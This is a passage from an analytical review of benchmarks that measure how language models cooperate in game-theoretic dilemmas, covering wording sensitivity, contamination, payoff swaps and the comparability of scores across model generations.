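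A change in wording can have a larger effect when two models play each other, because each defection may provoke another. Switching the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy of itself, compared with an average of 27 points across the four fixed opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the reverse, with a 1-point change against a copy and a 10-point change against fixed opponents. A benchmark with fixed opponents, such as Affonso's, could therefore miss much of the instability in play between models.

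The other changes in the table had smaller effects. The moralised version of the game replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. It raised cooperation by 19.3 points in GPT-5.2 but had little or no reliable effect in the other three models. This version also dropped the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", so the moral language may not explain the whole increase. The risk version described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

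The rise of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 can't have cooperated more than 80.7 per cent of the time under the standard description, yet it cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the same prose persona in the persona experiment. The researchers do not discuss this wording effect. One possible reason for it is that the standard description ends with an instruction to maximise total points, while the team's basic template for two models asks only for "a reasonable action".

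Scores changed least when the prompt varied how it presented past moves, as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini difference was not statistically significant, but its size suggests that the results were noisy more than it shows that the model's score is stable.

### From a payoff table to a story

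*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a much larger change of framing by placing simple two-player games in realistic, high-stakes situations. GPT-5.1 searched the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from AI, for those that involve several parties with strategic choices. It then wrote 1,816 scenarios and graded them for realism and correct game structure, and 1,535 passed. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

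Two members of the research team sorted 30 of the scenarios into game types from the text alone and agreed on 26, so the stories seem to preserve the structure of the games. Each of 15 models received the two sides of every story separately and made one choice for each. A model succeeded only if its two choices together gave the highest total payoff.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Success rate (%) |
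|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defection always pays more individually | 490 | 47 |
| Chicken | Aggression pays unless both are aggressive, which is the worst outcome | 379 | 77 |
| Stag hunt | The best option is risky unless both choose it | 317 | 57 |
| Coordination | Players must match without communicating | 180 | 80 |
| Battle of the sexes | Players want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47 |
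| No conflict | Nothing: one option is best for everyone | 28 | 100 |

Overall, models reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of cases. This measure is stricter than a cooperation rate because a single defection rules out the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated in 75 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's games and both defected in 9 per cent. If one side cooperated and the other defected in the remaining 16 per cent, the model cooperated about 83 per cent of the time. Yet the same model almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games.

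Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories from the same games and showed only the payoffs, with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 75 per cent), Claude Opus 4.5 (from 98 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (from 59 per cent). Of the 14 models in this test, only GPT-4o, at 29 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 8 per cent, still reached mutual cooperation at a measurable rate. With stories, the rate had ranged from 2 to 98 per cent across models, but nearly all of these differences disappeared when the models saw only the payoffs.

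Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero matches its behaviour in CoopEval's one-shot games, which also had neutral labels and no story. The size of its drop shows that a story can matter at least as much as repetition for this model.

In the "no conflict" games, a single option is best for everyone. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, still failed every one of them when it was given only the payoffs. It also defected in every prisoner's dilemma presented this way. A habit of picking the same label or position would explain both results better than self-interest does.

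In a milder test, the researchers kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the rate of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 points on average, and the rate of choices that formed a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 points. The best-outcome rate fell by 15 to 30 points in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models. It barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. A benchmark that states the payoffs could therefore rank models differently from one that leaves them implicit.

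The written reasoning of four models offers a possible explanation. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify 12,255 reasoning traces. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points more common in traces that led to poor joint outcomes than in those that led to the best ones. Arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common in traces that led to the best outcomes. Numerical payoffs may encourage models to focus on their own payoff. But the link between arguments and outcomes is only a correlation, and models may not always write down what determines their choices.

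Shuffling the order of the options in the coordination games also reduced success by 10.5 points on average, because many models had been matching by choosing whichever option came first. GPT-4o dropped from 69 to 52 per cent, about the 50 per cent expected if both players chose by tossing a coin.

A story can also add consequences that the payoffs leave out. In one scenario, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial each choose between obtaining full informed consent and pressuring patients to enrol. Defecting harms the patients, who are not players in the game, so a model may refuse to do it out of concern for them, without any wish to cooperate with the other psychiatrist. Claude Opus 4.5's 98 per cent may therefore reflect training against harmful conduct as much as cooperativeness. A company that wants an agent to keep deals with suppliers would need to know how much of that figure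 comes from cooperativeness.

The same problem affects the benchmark's tests of ways to improve cooperation, each of which adds a short passage to the story. A mediator worked best, raising the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 points across six models, while contracts raised it by only 3. In CoopEval, contracts did better than mediation. The wording probably explains part of this difference. GT-HarmBench's mediator passage recommends the cooperative action outright, so a model that simply follows advice will score well. Its contract passage binds only the other party, and in a prisoner's dilemma a player still does better by defecting against someone who is sure to cooperate. In chicken, the contract passage told each side that the other would back down, and mutual crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

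### Single sentences and generated scenarios

Changes much smaller than a whole story can also affect cooperation. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested a pre-filled value, or default, in two games, one about taking from a shared resource and one about contributing to a common fund. In both games, the default moved models' choices towards that value. Phrasing the default as a permission weakened this effect in both games, while phrasing it as an instruction strengthened it only in the resource game. The same model could favour the default under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. The researchers conclude that susceptibility is "a property of the prompt-model pair, not of the model alone".

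The default sentence also had less effect when models had only a few amounts to choose from, and a benchmark designer may treat the number of options as a technical detail.

Rankings are especially unreliable when a change in framing makes some models cooperate more and others less, as Han and colleagues found when they rescaled payoffs in five languages. If a change of units lowered every model's cooperation score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same.

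In *Framing the Game* (2025), Robinson and Burden used a program to generate many short scenarios with the same underlying game but different contextual features. Models' responses varied considerably, but the variation was largely predictable from those features. A benchmark could use this method, instead of one handwritten story, to estimate how a model's behavior differs between, say, business and personal settings.

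Rewording sometimes has little effect, as when *Corrupted by Reasoning* tried different narratives for its public goods game. One possible reason is that in a game of 15 rounds, the other players' moves soon affect a model's choices more than the opening story does. This can't be a general rule, because the list and the prose persona produced a huge gap over ten rounds. Researchers have to test whether wording affects a game before they can assume it doesn't.

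### How many wordings does a ranking need?

Repeating a test with the same prompt reveals very little of this instability. Cobben and colleagues reran 278 of their scenarios five times with 13 models. On average, a model's overall success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, and 92 per cent of individual outcomes matched the most common one for that scenario and model. The benchmark is very reliable by this measure, but the reruns did not test changes in wording, which often should not affect a score either.

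A simple calculation shows what follows for rankings. Suppose that the models' true average cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that each wording shifts each model by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If a benchmark averages $k$ independent wordings, its reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_W^2/k},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the true spread between models and $\sigma_W$ is the spread of the wording effects. The formula gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. With one wording it is

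$$\frac{400}{400+900}\approx 0.31$$

and with ten it is

$$\frac{400}{400+90}\approx 0.82.$$

When a benchmark uses only one prompt wording, about two-thirds of the variation in scores comes from the choice of wording. If the models' true cooperation rates and the wording effects are normally distributed, the benchmark puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ten wordings, the figure rises to about 86 per cent. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes about 20 wordings.

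The 30-point figure is an assumption, but the persona experiment suggests it is plausible. The shifts from prose to list for the four models were −75, −78, −36 and −1 points, with a standard deviation of 36. Each shift is a difference between two wordings, so dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation for a single wording, about 26 points. The same calculation for the moralised game gives only about 8 points, and at that level a single wording would have a reliability of 0.85. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two results show that the number of wordings a benchmark needs depends heavily on which features of the prompt vary.

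Ten light edits of one prompt will probably share most of their errors, so averaging over them helps far less than averaging over ten independent wordings. If all ten tell the model to maximise its points, the average will not show how it behaves without that instruction. Averaging also does not remove a shift that affects all models equally, and although such a shift preserves their ranking, it distorts the measured level of cooperation.

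### Noise or information?

The reliability calculation treats wording as noise, which is reasonable for the persona's format. A bulleted list means the same as a sentence, so a score meant to describe a model's general tendency should not depend on which one the prompt uses. More runs of the same prompt would reduce sampling error but not this noise, because GPT-5.2 consistently cooperated much less when the persona was written as a list.

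In other cases, framing gives the model real information about its situation. The names "Wall Street Game" and "Community Game" suggested to students how others were likely to behave and what behaviour was appropriate. A bare payoff table and a story about patients differ even more. In GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, adding stories raised mutual cooperation in all 14 models, though by between 2 and 98 points. If wording were only noise, the stories should have raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others. Averaging the story and the bare game would give Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 49 per cent, which does not describe its behaviour in either version.

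The swap from "similar" to "different" falls somewhere in between. It changed the prompt's emphasis but not the facts, and people respond to emphasis too. When a model answers differently because the same facts were described in another way, that is not necessarily a defect of language models.

Ye and colleagues call a change to a test context-relevant if it corresponds to something meaningful in the situation under study, and context-irrelevant if it only reflects how the researchers built the test. They class the framing of the game as relevant, and how the persona and past moves are formatted as irrelevant. If a result changes with a relevant condition, researchers should limit their claim to the conditions in which it holds. If it changes with an irrelevant one, the result may be an artifact of the test's design.

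The classification needs some adjustment for AI agents, because Ye and colleagues are mainly concerned with simulations in which language models stand in for people. People don't come with bulleted instructions, so a bullet point is irrelevant to a claim about human cooperation. A purchasing agent does come with written instructions, so their format is relevant to a claim about how it will cooperate. If a company's instructions resemble the list under which GPT-5.2 cooperated 23 per cent of the time, an average over many formats could badly mislead the company, and it would do better to test the instructions it plans to use. Someone who publishes a general ranking can't know what each user will write, and so needs to test many wordings.

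### The proposed audit and its cost

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests that support it. They propose an audit guided by a taxonomy called TRAILS. The taxonomy lists changes to the simulated system itself (such as its model, memory, interaction rules or population) and changes to how the prompt presents the same system (such as its format, instruction order, wording or record of past events).

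In the audit, the researcher first states the claim and decides which changes are relevant to it. Before looking at the results, the researcher also sets a limit on how much they can vary without undermining the claim. The audit ends with one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. It found the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably in the ten-round game to be implementation-sensitive because of the persona's format. The way the prompt presented past moves had a smaller effect, and the verdict on that effect depends on the limit, so the researcher should choose the limit in advance.

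Ye and colleagues used three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four ways of presenting past moves. Testing every combination would take 36 conditions, or 21,600 replies per model with 30 runs of ten rounds and two players. They instead changed one feature at a time, which takes ten conditions and 6,000 replies. As a result, they can't tell whether the moralised game would restore cooperation under the list persona.

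The researchers accept that no study can test everything. They suggest that an exploratory result needs only a modest audit, while a claim meant to guide policy needs the most demanding one. Auditors should first test the features most likely to affect the claim, and report which ones remain untested. The researchers call for shared libraries of prompt variations so that small laboratories don't have to write their own.

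A benchmark that ranks models can use more wordings without more runs, which weakens the objection about cost. The worst case for sampling error is a model that is equally likely to cooperate throughout a run or not at all. In that case, with the invented figures above and sampling error included in the formula, thirty runs with one wording give a reliability of about 0.29. Three runs with each of ten wordings require the same number of replies and give about 0.70. The main addition is human work, since somebody has to write the ten versions and check that they still describe the same game.

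## What happens when a model already knows the game?

Ten new wordings of the prisoner's dilemma still describe the same game, and every large language model has been trained on many discussions of it. These include textbooks, lecture notes and research papers, some of which report how earlier language models played. Contamination means that a model's training data include the test items or standard discussions of them, and for a famous game they are certain to include the discussions.

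Contamination raises a model's score on a mathematics test by exposing it to the right answers beforehand. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found strong signs that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had seen problems from three well-known mathematics benchmarks, although the models also did well on newer problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Most of the six models tested lost accuracy as the wording became less like the original, and the average loss reached 20 percentage points in law and ethics.

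Whether a player should defect in a social dilemma depends on what the player wants, so there is no right answer to leak into the training data. The data do contain several answers that a model can repeat, and some raise its cooperation score while others lower it.

### What a model can remember

The textbook argument for defection lowers cooperation scores, above all in one-shot games and in games with a known last round. A payoff table and an instruction to maximise points probably prompt a model to use it. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games that includes the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-3.5 mostly chose the cheap one. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its score rose by 78.5 points on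 a 100-point scale that rewards the expensive choice. The model may have recalled the argument for defection or worked it out, and because the argument is valid, both would lead to the same choice.

Knowledge of experiments on these games mostly raises a model's score. Researchers who study repeated games praise tit-for-tat, and experimenters report that people start out fairly cooperative and become less so. A model that follows these findings will cooperate first, then reciprocate, and perhaps defect near the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly that in Affonso's games, but a model that had never read about tit-for-tat might do the same if it found that the strategy worked. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is over-represented in training data, which might help explain why the models they tested cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in the repeated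 public goods game.

A model may also remember a benchmark's own items, and the effect depends on how the benchmark scores them. GAMA-Bench treats contributing nothing as the best play in its public goods game, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro earned a perfect 100 by free-riding. GT-HarmBench, the set of high-stakes stories by Cobben and colleagues, counts a prisoner's dilemma as a success only if both sides cooperate. A model trained on both sets of results would learn to free-ride from the first and to cooperate from the second. Memorised items could also make a score look more reliable than it is, because the model would repeat a remembered answer every time it got the same prompt.

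### Does recognising a game determine how a model plays it?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, tested whether 14 models recognized a game from an experiment on how conventions form. Two players each pick a letter, F or J, and gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 if they don't. Barrie and Törnberg showed each model the rules ten times and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what to do after a success and how play would end. Although the prompt used neutral letters and never named the game, most of the models identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice. They were less good at predicting how the whole group would end up.

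*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that recognising a game doesn't prove that recall drives play. In the experiment it defends, models in a population kept meeting new partners. If each model had followed its own advice to stick to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed, yet it did. A small committed minority could also overturn an established convention, although the standard advice at that point is to keep to it.

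These are good arguments, but they apply least to the prisoner's dilemma. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose their game because nothing in the literature determines which letter should win. They accept that leakage is a greater risk in games with a known best strategy or a famous human result, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, most models attributed their choices to existing literature. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with what one would expect.

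Another part of the reply is that models in prisoner's dilemma experiments have played like neither typical humans nor perfectly rational agents. This is evidence against the models reciting a single answer, but a model that mixed the textbook argument for defecting with tit-for-tat would also match neither group.

### Changing the numbers

A more direct test is to change the game and see whether play changes as it should. Huang and colleagues did this with ten copies of GPT-3.5. In their standard public goods game, each contributed token returned only a fifth of a token to its owner. The copies contributed similar amounts when the return fell to zero. They may have been reproducing memorized human behavior in such games, but the researchers attributed the result to a failure to understand the rules.

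Their guessing game supports the same conclusion. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. GPT-3.5's choices averaged 34.59, and they also averaged 34.59 when the target was half the average. In an experiment that the researchers cite, people averaged 36.73 and 27.05 in the two versions. These figures suggest that the model ignored the change. But its answers were partly random, so an exact match to two decimals would be a surprising coincidence, and one of the figures may be a copying error. GPT-3.5 also started at about 50 and gradually chose lower numbers, whereas a model reciting the theoretical solution would have started at 0.

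*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models played poorly when the payoff numbers changed, even if the solution stayed the same. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Poor play after such a change could also mean either that a model was relying on its memory of the original game or that it calculates badly.

### A swap that separates computing from reciting

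A useful test changes the game in a way that should alter the model's choice. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma and swaps the payoffs of 4 and 6.

| | Dilemma: other cooperates | Dilemma: other defects | After the swap: other cooperates | After the swap: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
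| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The new game is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best if the other player cooperates too. Let $p$ be the chance that the other player cooperates. In a single round, cooperating is then worth more than defecting if

$$6p + (1-p) > 4p + 2(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/3$. A model that recites "defection dominates" will defect in both games. A model that computes will defect in a one-shot dilemma but cooperate in the stag hunt unless it thinks its partner is quite likely to defect. Renaming the actions "Stag" and "Hare" without touching the payoffs gives the opposite test, since a model that computes should then change nothing.

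The researchers paired each set of payoffs with each set of labels and had models play all four versions for 16 rounds each. The prompt gave the rules without naming the game and told the model to maximise its points. Models played against copies of themselves and several simple programs. The table shows cooperation rates between copies, averaged over nine pairings of prompt styles with five games each. The averages come from rates rounded to one decimal place, so they could be a few percentage points off.

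| Model | Dilemma, usual labels (%) | Dilemma, stag-hunt labels (%) | Stag hunt, usual labels (%) | Stag hunt, stag-hunt labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | 86 | 57 | 69 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 18 | 44 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12 | 7 | 67 | 72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 16 |

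The columns follow the payoffs rather than the paper's headings, because the headings on two sets of results are almost certainly swapped. Two players who always cooperate earn 64 points each in the dilemma and 96 in the stag hunt. The results headed as a change of labels alone show full cooperation and 96 points each, which is impossible with the dilemma's payoffs, while those headed as a change of both labels and payoffs show 64. The paper reports that new labels alone made models slower to read simple programs and more cooperative towards them. Once the headings are swapped, that effect appears in the version with new payoffs, and new labels alone made very little difference to how most models played against the programs.

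Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking shows the clearest sign of computing its choices from the payoffs. Changing the payoffs moved its cooperation rate by at least 55 points, while changing the labels moved it by about 5. DeepSeek R1 barely responded to either change. Georgousis and colleagues describe it as cautious, but caution is a weak reason to defect when cooperation is the better choice at any $p$ above one-third. Its play is consistent with repeating a memorized argument for defection, but also with correctly predicting that its own copy will defect.

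Mistral Large cooperated about 90 per cent of the time when the labels and payoffs formed a familiar pair and about 63 per cent when they did not, a difference that would not appear if the model used only the payoffs.

The test shows almost nothing about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers interpreted the models' 96 points in the stag hunt as sensitivity to the new incentives, but both models had already cooperated in every round of the dilemma and simply continued when the payoffs rose. A model that always cooperates with a cooperative partner would get the same results without reading the payoffs.

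A program that alternates between cooperation and defection is a better test opponent, because it plays the same way whatever the payoffs are. In the dilemma, the best reply is to defect throughout, which earns 64 points. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking earned 63.4 with the plainest prompt. In the stag hunt with the usual labels, copying the alternation would also earn 64, while cooperating throughout would earn 56 and defecting throughout would earn 48. The same model earned 48.8, and no model averaged more than 58 with any prompt. So even the model that adapted best to a copy of itself mostly failed to take advantage of the new payoffs against this program.

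Rock-paper-scissors gives a sharper test because it has a single equilibrium, although it involves no cooperation. In the ordinary game, each move should come up a third of the time. The researchers tripled the stakes when rock meets paper. The balanced strategy is then to play scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two 20 per cent each:

$$\text{payoff of rock} = -3(0.2) + 1(0.6) = 0,$$

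and the same sum gives zero for paper and scissors. Many models stayed close to a third each. An opponent could exploit this by always playing paper, for an average gain of two-thirds of a point per round. Here the familiar answer does seem to have survived a change that made it wrong, though some of these models may simply have been unable to work out the new one.

### Looking for memorised items

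Other tests check directly whether models have memorised the material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* hid parts of MMLU questions and asked models to fill them in. DeepSeek R1 partly reconstructed hidden answer options in 76.6 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent expected by chance, but it scored zero for exact recall on a related measure. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from video games, gave models shuffled frames from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* and asked them to put the frames in order. A few models did moderately well, but scores on this task did not correlate significantly with how well the models played. Remembering some of a game's material therefore does not necessarily explain how models rank.

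The hidden-item test is harder to apply to a social dilemma. If a prompt gives the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection as 3 and 1 and hides the other two, a model that fills in 5 and 0 has shown only that it has learned the usual numbers, and it may never have seen that benchmark. The test would need items with unusual payoffs or distinctive stories, such as the wording of one GT-HarmBench scenario. Barrie and Törnberg suggest measuring how well a model predicts the text of a prompt, since it should predict text it has seen before more accurately, or looking for signs of recognition inside the model. They consider it an open question whether either method would work for simulations of this kind.

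### What the remedies cost

Neutral labels are the easiest remedy, and they stop a model from reacting to the word "cooperate". But the F and J experiment showed that they don't hide the structure of a game. They may even make a model more likely to use the textbook argument, because a bare table with options called A and B looks like an exercise in a game theory course. They also remove the context that a real agent would have.

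Changing the payoffs costs comparability. In a repeated dilemma, let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation and $P$ the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperation under grim trigger pays if the chance of another round is at least

$$\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

For payoffs of 6, 4 and 2, the threshold is one half. Changing the 6 to an 8 raises it to two-thirds, so a model that cooperates less in the new version may have calculated correctly. Designers can choose new numbers that keep the threshold constant, but the rescaling experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that scores would still change. If a swap produces a stag hunt, the results are no longer comparable with those from the original game. They can show whether a model reads payoffs, but averaging them into a cooperation score would mix two meanings of cooperation.

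Keeping test items private protects against a model memorizing them, but the model can still recognize a familiar game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders can't check whether the stories fit the games or whether the scoring is sensible, so they have to trust whoever holds the set. Running the test on a commercial model also sends the items to its developer. The holder can replace the items periodically, but needs to keep some old ones so that new scores can be compared with earlier ones. Generated vignettes make replacement easy, though they are usually based on the same few games.

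Researchers could also use a completely new game. Barrie and Törnberg mention this solution, but object that someone would have to devise a new model of human behaviour worth studying. They conclude that leakage in such simulations appears intractable without strict control over the training data. Researchers would also have to run the new game with people, since no human results would exist for comparison, and the first publication would begin to contaminate it.

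### Does it matter if the deployed model knows the game too?

One reply is that a purchasing agent built on a model has read whatever the model has read, so removing the effects of that reading would make a test less like deployment. Barrie and Törnberg note that people also bring prior knowledge to these games, and cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium outcomes more often than others. An employer predicting how an economist will negotiate has no reason to discount what the economist learned at university.

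The reply works if the same cues appear in benchmarks and in real use. A benchmark prompt usually sets out two options, all the payoffs and the history of play. A purchasing agent sees emails, delivery dates and a budget, and nobody tells it what the supplier stands to gain. Recall may not fully explain the gap between stories and bare games in GT-HarmBench, but the gap shows that whatever drives defection in the bare game often has little effect once a story replaces the payoff table.

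Of the three claims a score might support, the one about level is the most vulnerable to recall, because a payoff table may remind a model of an argument that a supplier's email would not. A ranking survives if recall shifts all models by about the same amount, but the contrast between DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 makes that doubtful. Recall could also undermine claims about direction, though less obviously. A model could remember from the literature that repetition encourages cooperation and reproduce that effect in a game that announces further rounds, yet fail to show it at work because it doesn't notice that it will deal with the same supplier again.

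Researchers could easily test whether recognising a game changes how a model cooperates. They could give models records of realistic dealings, ask in a separate conversation what game, if any, each one resembles, and compare cooperation rates between the recognised and unrecognised cases. If the rates were similar, recall would matter much less for prediction, but if they differed, a benchmark would need to match how often models recognise a game in real work.

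## Can scores from different years be compared?

A cooperation score from 2023 and one from 2026 usually come from different models, prompts, opponents and games, so comparing them can't show whether models have become more cooperative. It is better to test older and newer models on the same games at about the same time. Affonso did this with 25 models from seven developers and found that cooperation changed greatly between generations, rising at some companies and falling at others.

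### The 38-game battery

The battery has ten games about cooperation, six about coordination, five about thinking several steps ahead, four each about competition and risk, and three each about fairness, trust and negotiation. Only the ten cooperation games count towards the cooperation rate. They are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, the diner's dilemma, a game about a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, and one about a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of people go. Most games lasted ten rounds.

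In one of the ten games, the cooperation rate can understate how well two players work together. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 0. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each, more than if they always cooperated, but each has a cooperation rate of only 50 per cent.

Models played similarly in some groups of games. For example, they coordinated successfully in 62 to 85 per cent of cases. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso calls a 48-fold difference. That ratio is imprecise, because GPT-5 Nano's confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent, so the difference could be anywhere from 38-fold to 72-fold.

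| Model line | Cooperation rate, older → newer (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3 → GPT-4.1 38.5 → GPT-5 6.3 |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1 → GPT-5 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7 → GPT-5.3 23.0 → GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3 → Gemini 2.5 28.5 → Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2 → Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0 → Claude 4.6 70.9 |
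| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4 → Claude 4.6 71.5 |

Affonso reports that the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's. The OpenAI series starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano, so part of the fall comes from switching to a smaller model. The rate still fell from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent within the Mini line. OpenAI's larger models show no steady decline, since GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3. Google's rise stopped with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

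Defection rose from about 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, so it less than doubled. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company moving from the first model to the second would get one that defects 33 times more often. The number 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

Some differences between models show up only in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 per cent of ninth rounds and 56.9 per cent of tenth rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 54.1 per cent to zero. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself while Gemini builds up trust and then exploits it, but concedes that Claude may not be applying backward induction. Claude would also produce much the same result if it were copying its partner's last move.

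A ten-round average barely shows this contrast because the last round is only a tenth of the average. If a new version of Claude switched to Gemini's last-round behaviour and changed nothing else, its cooperation score would fall by less than 6 points.

### Could the opponents explain the differences?

The 25 models did not all face the same opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. The nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and the Sonnet and Opus models, played only the fixed strategies, once each. A reciprocating model's score depends on its opponents, so the difference in opponents could affect the comparison.

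Affonso's supplement reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The last column below uses these rates to estimate how the models would compare if every model's opponents cooperated half the time. The estimate leaves out first rounds because they follow no earlier move.

| Model | Opponents' cooperation (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Actual rate, rounds 2–10 (%) | Rate with an even mix (%) |
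|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 68 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 46 | 43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 32 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 31 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 44 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 28 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 52 | 42 |

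The fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, two of OpenAI's small models, would hold against any mix of opponents. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 18.3 per cent of the time even after a defection, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5 per cent of the time after cooperation. The rise from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would also hold unless opponents defected in more than about 92 per cent of rounds.

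Opponents matter more in comparisons between Anthropic's models. Affonso attributes the gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models to training that makes more capable models more cooperative. In rounds 2 to 10, Opus 4.6 cooperated 31 points more than Haiku 4.5. With an even mix of opponents, the gap would be about 12 points, and even with opponents that always cooperated, it would be only 24. So at least a fifth of the measured gap, and probably much more, comes from how the opponents behaved.

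This calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes that only the opponent's last move matters, although some models respond to a defection by defecting for the rest of the game. It also removes some of a model's own influence, since strategies such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player that cooperates. A cleaner comparison would use only the games against fixed strategies, which all 25 models played. Affonso has published the data, so this comparison would require no new games.

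The paper reports a total of 51,906 trials, but it describes one design with 54,560 trials and another with about 3,300, which together come to nearly 6,000 more. The counts for individual models do add up to 51,906, with 47,969 for the 16 cheaper models and 3,937 for the frontier models, so the design figures are probably planned totals.

Even the 16 models in the same design have very different trial counts, from 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the counts are sorted by size, each differs from the next by an average of 200, close to the 190 trials (38 games, five times each) that one extra opponent would add. This suggests that Affonso's software recorded each game between two models under only one of them. If so, Qwen's score comes almost entirely from games against itself and fixed strategies, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's includes games against every opponent.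 This would have little effect on the OpenAI and Google series, because the models within each have fairly similar counts.
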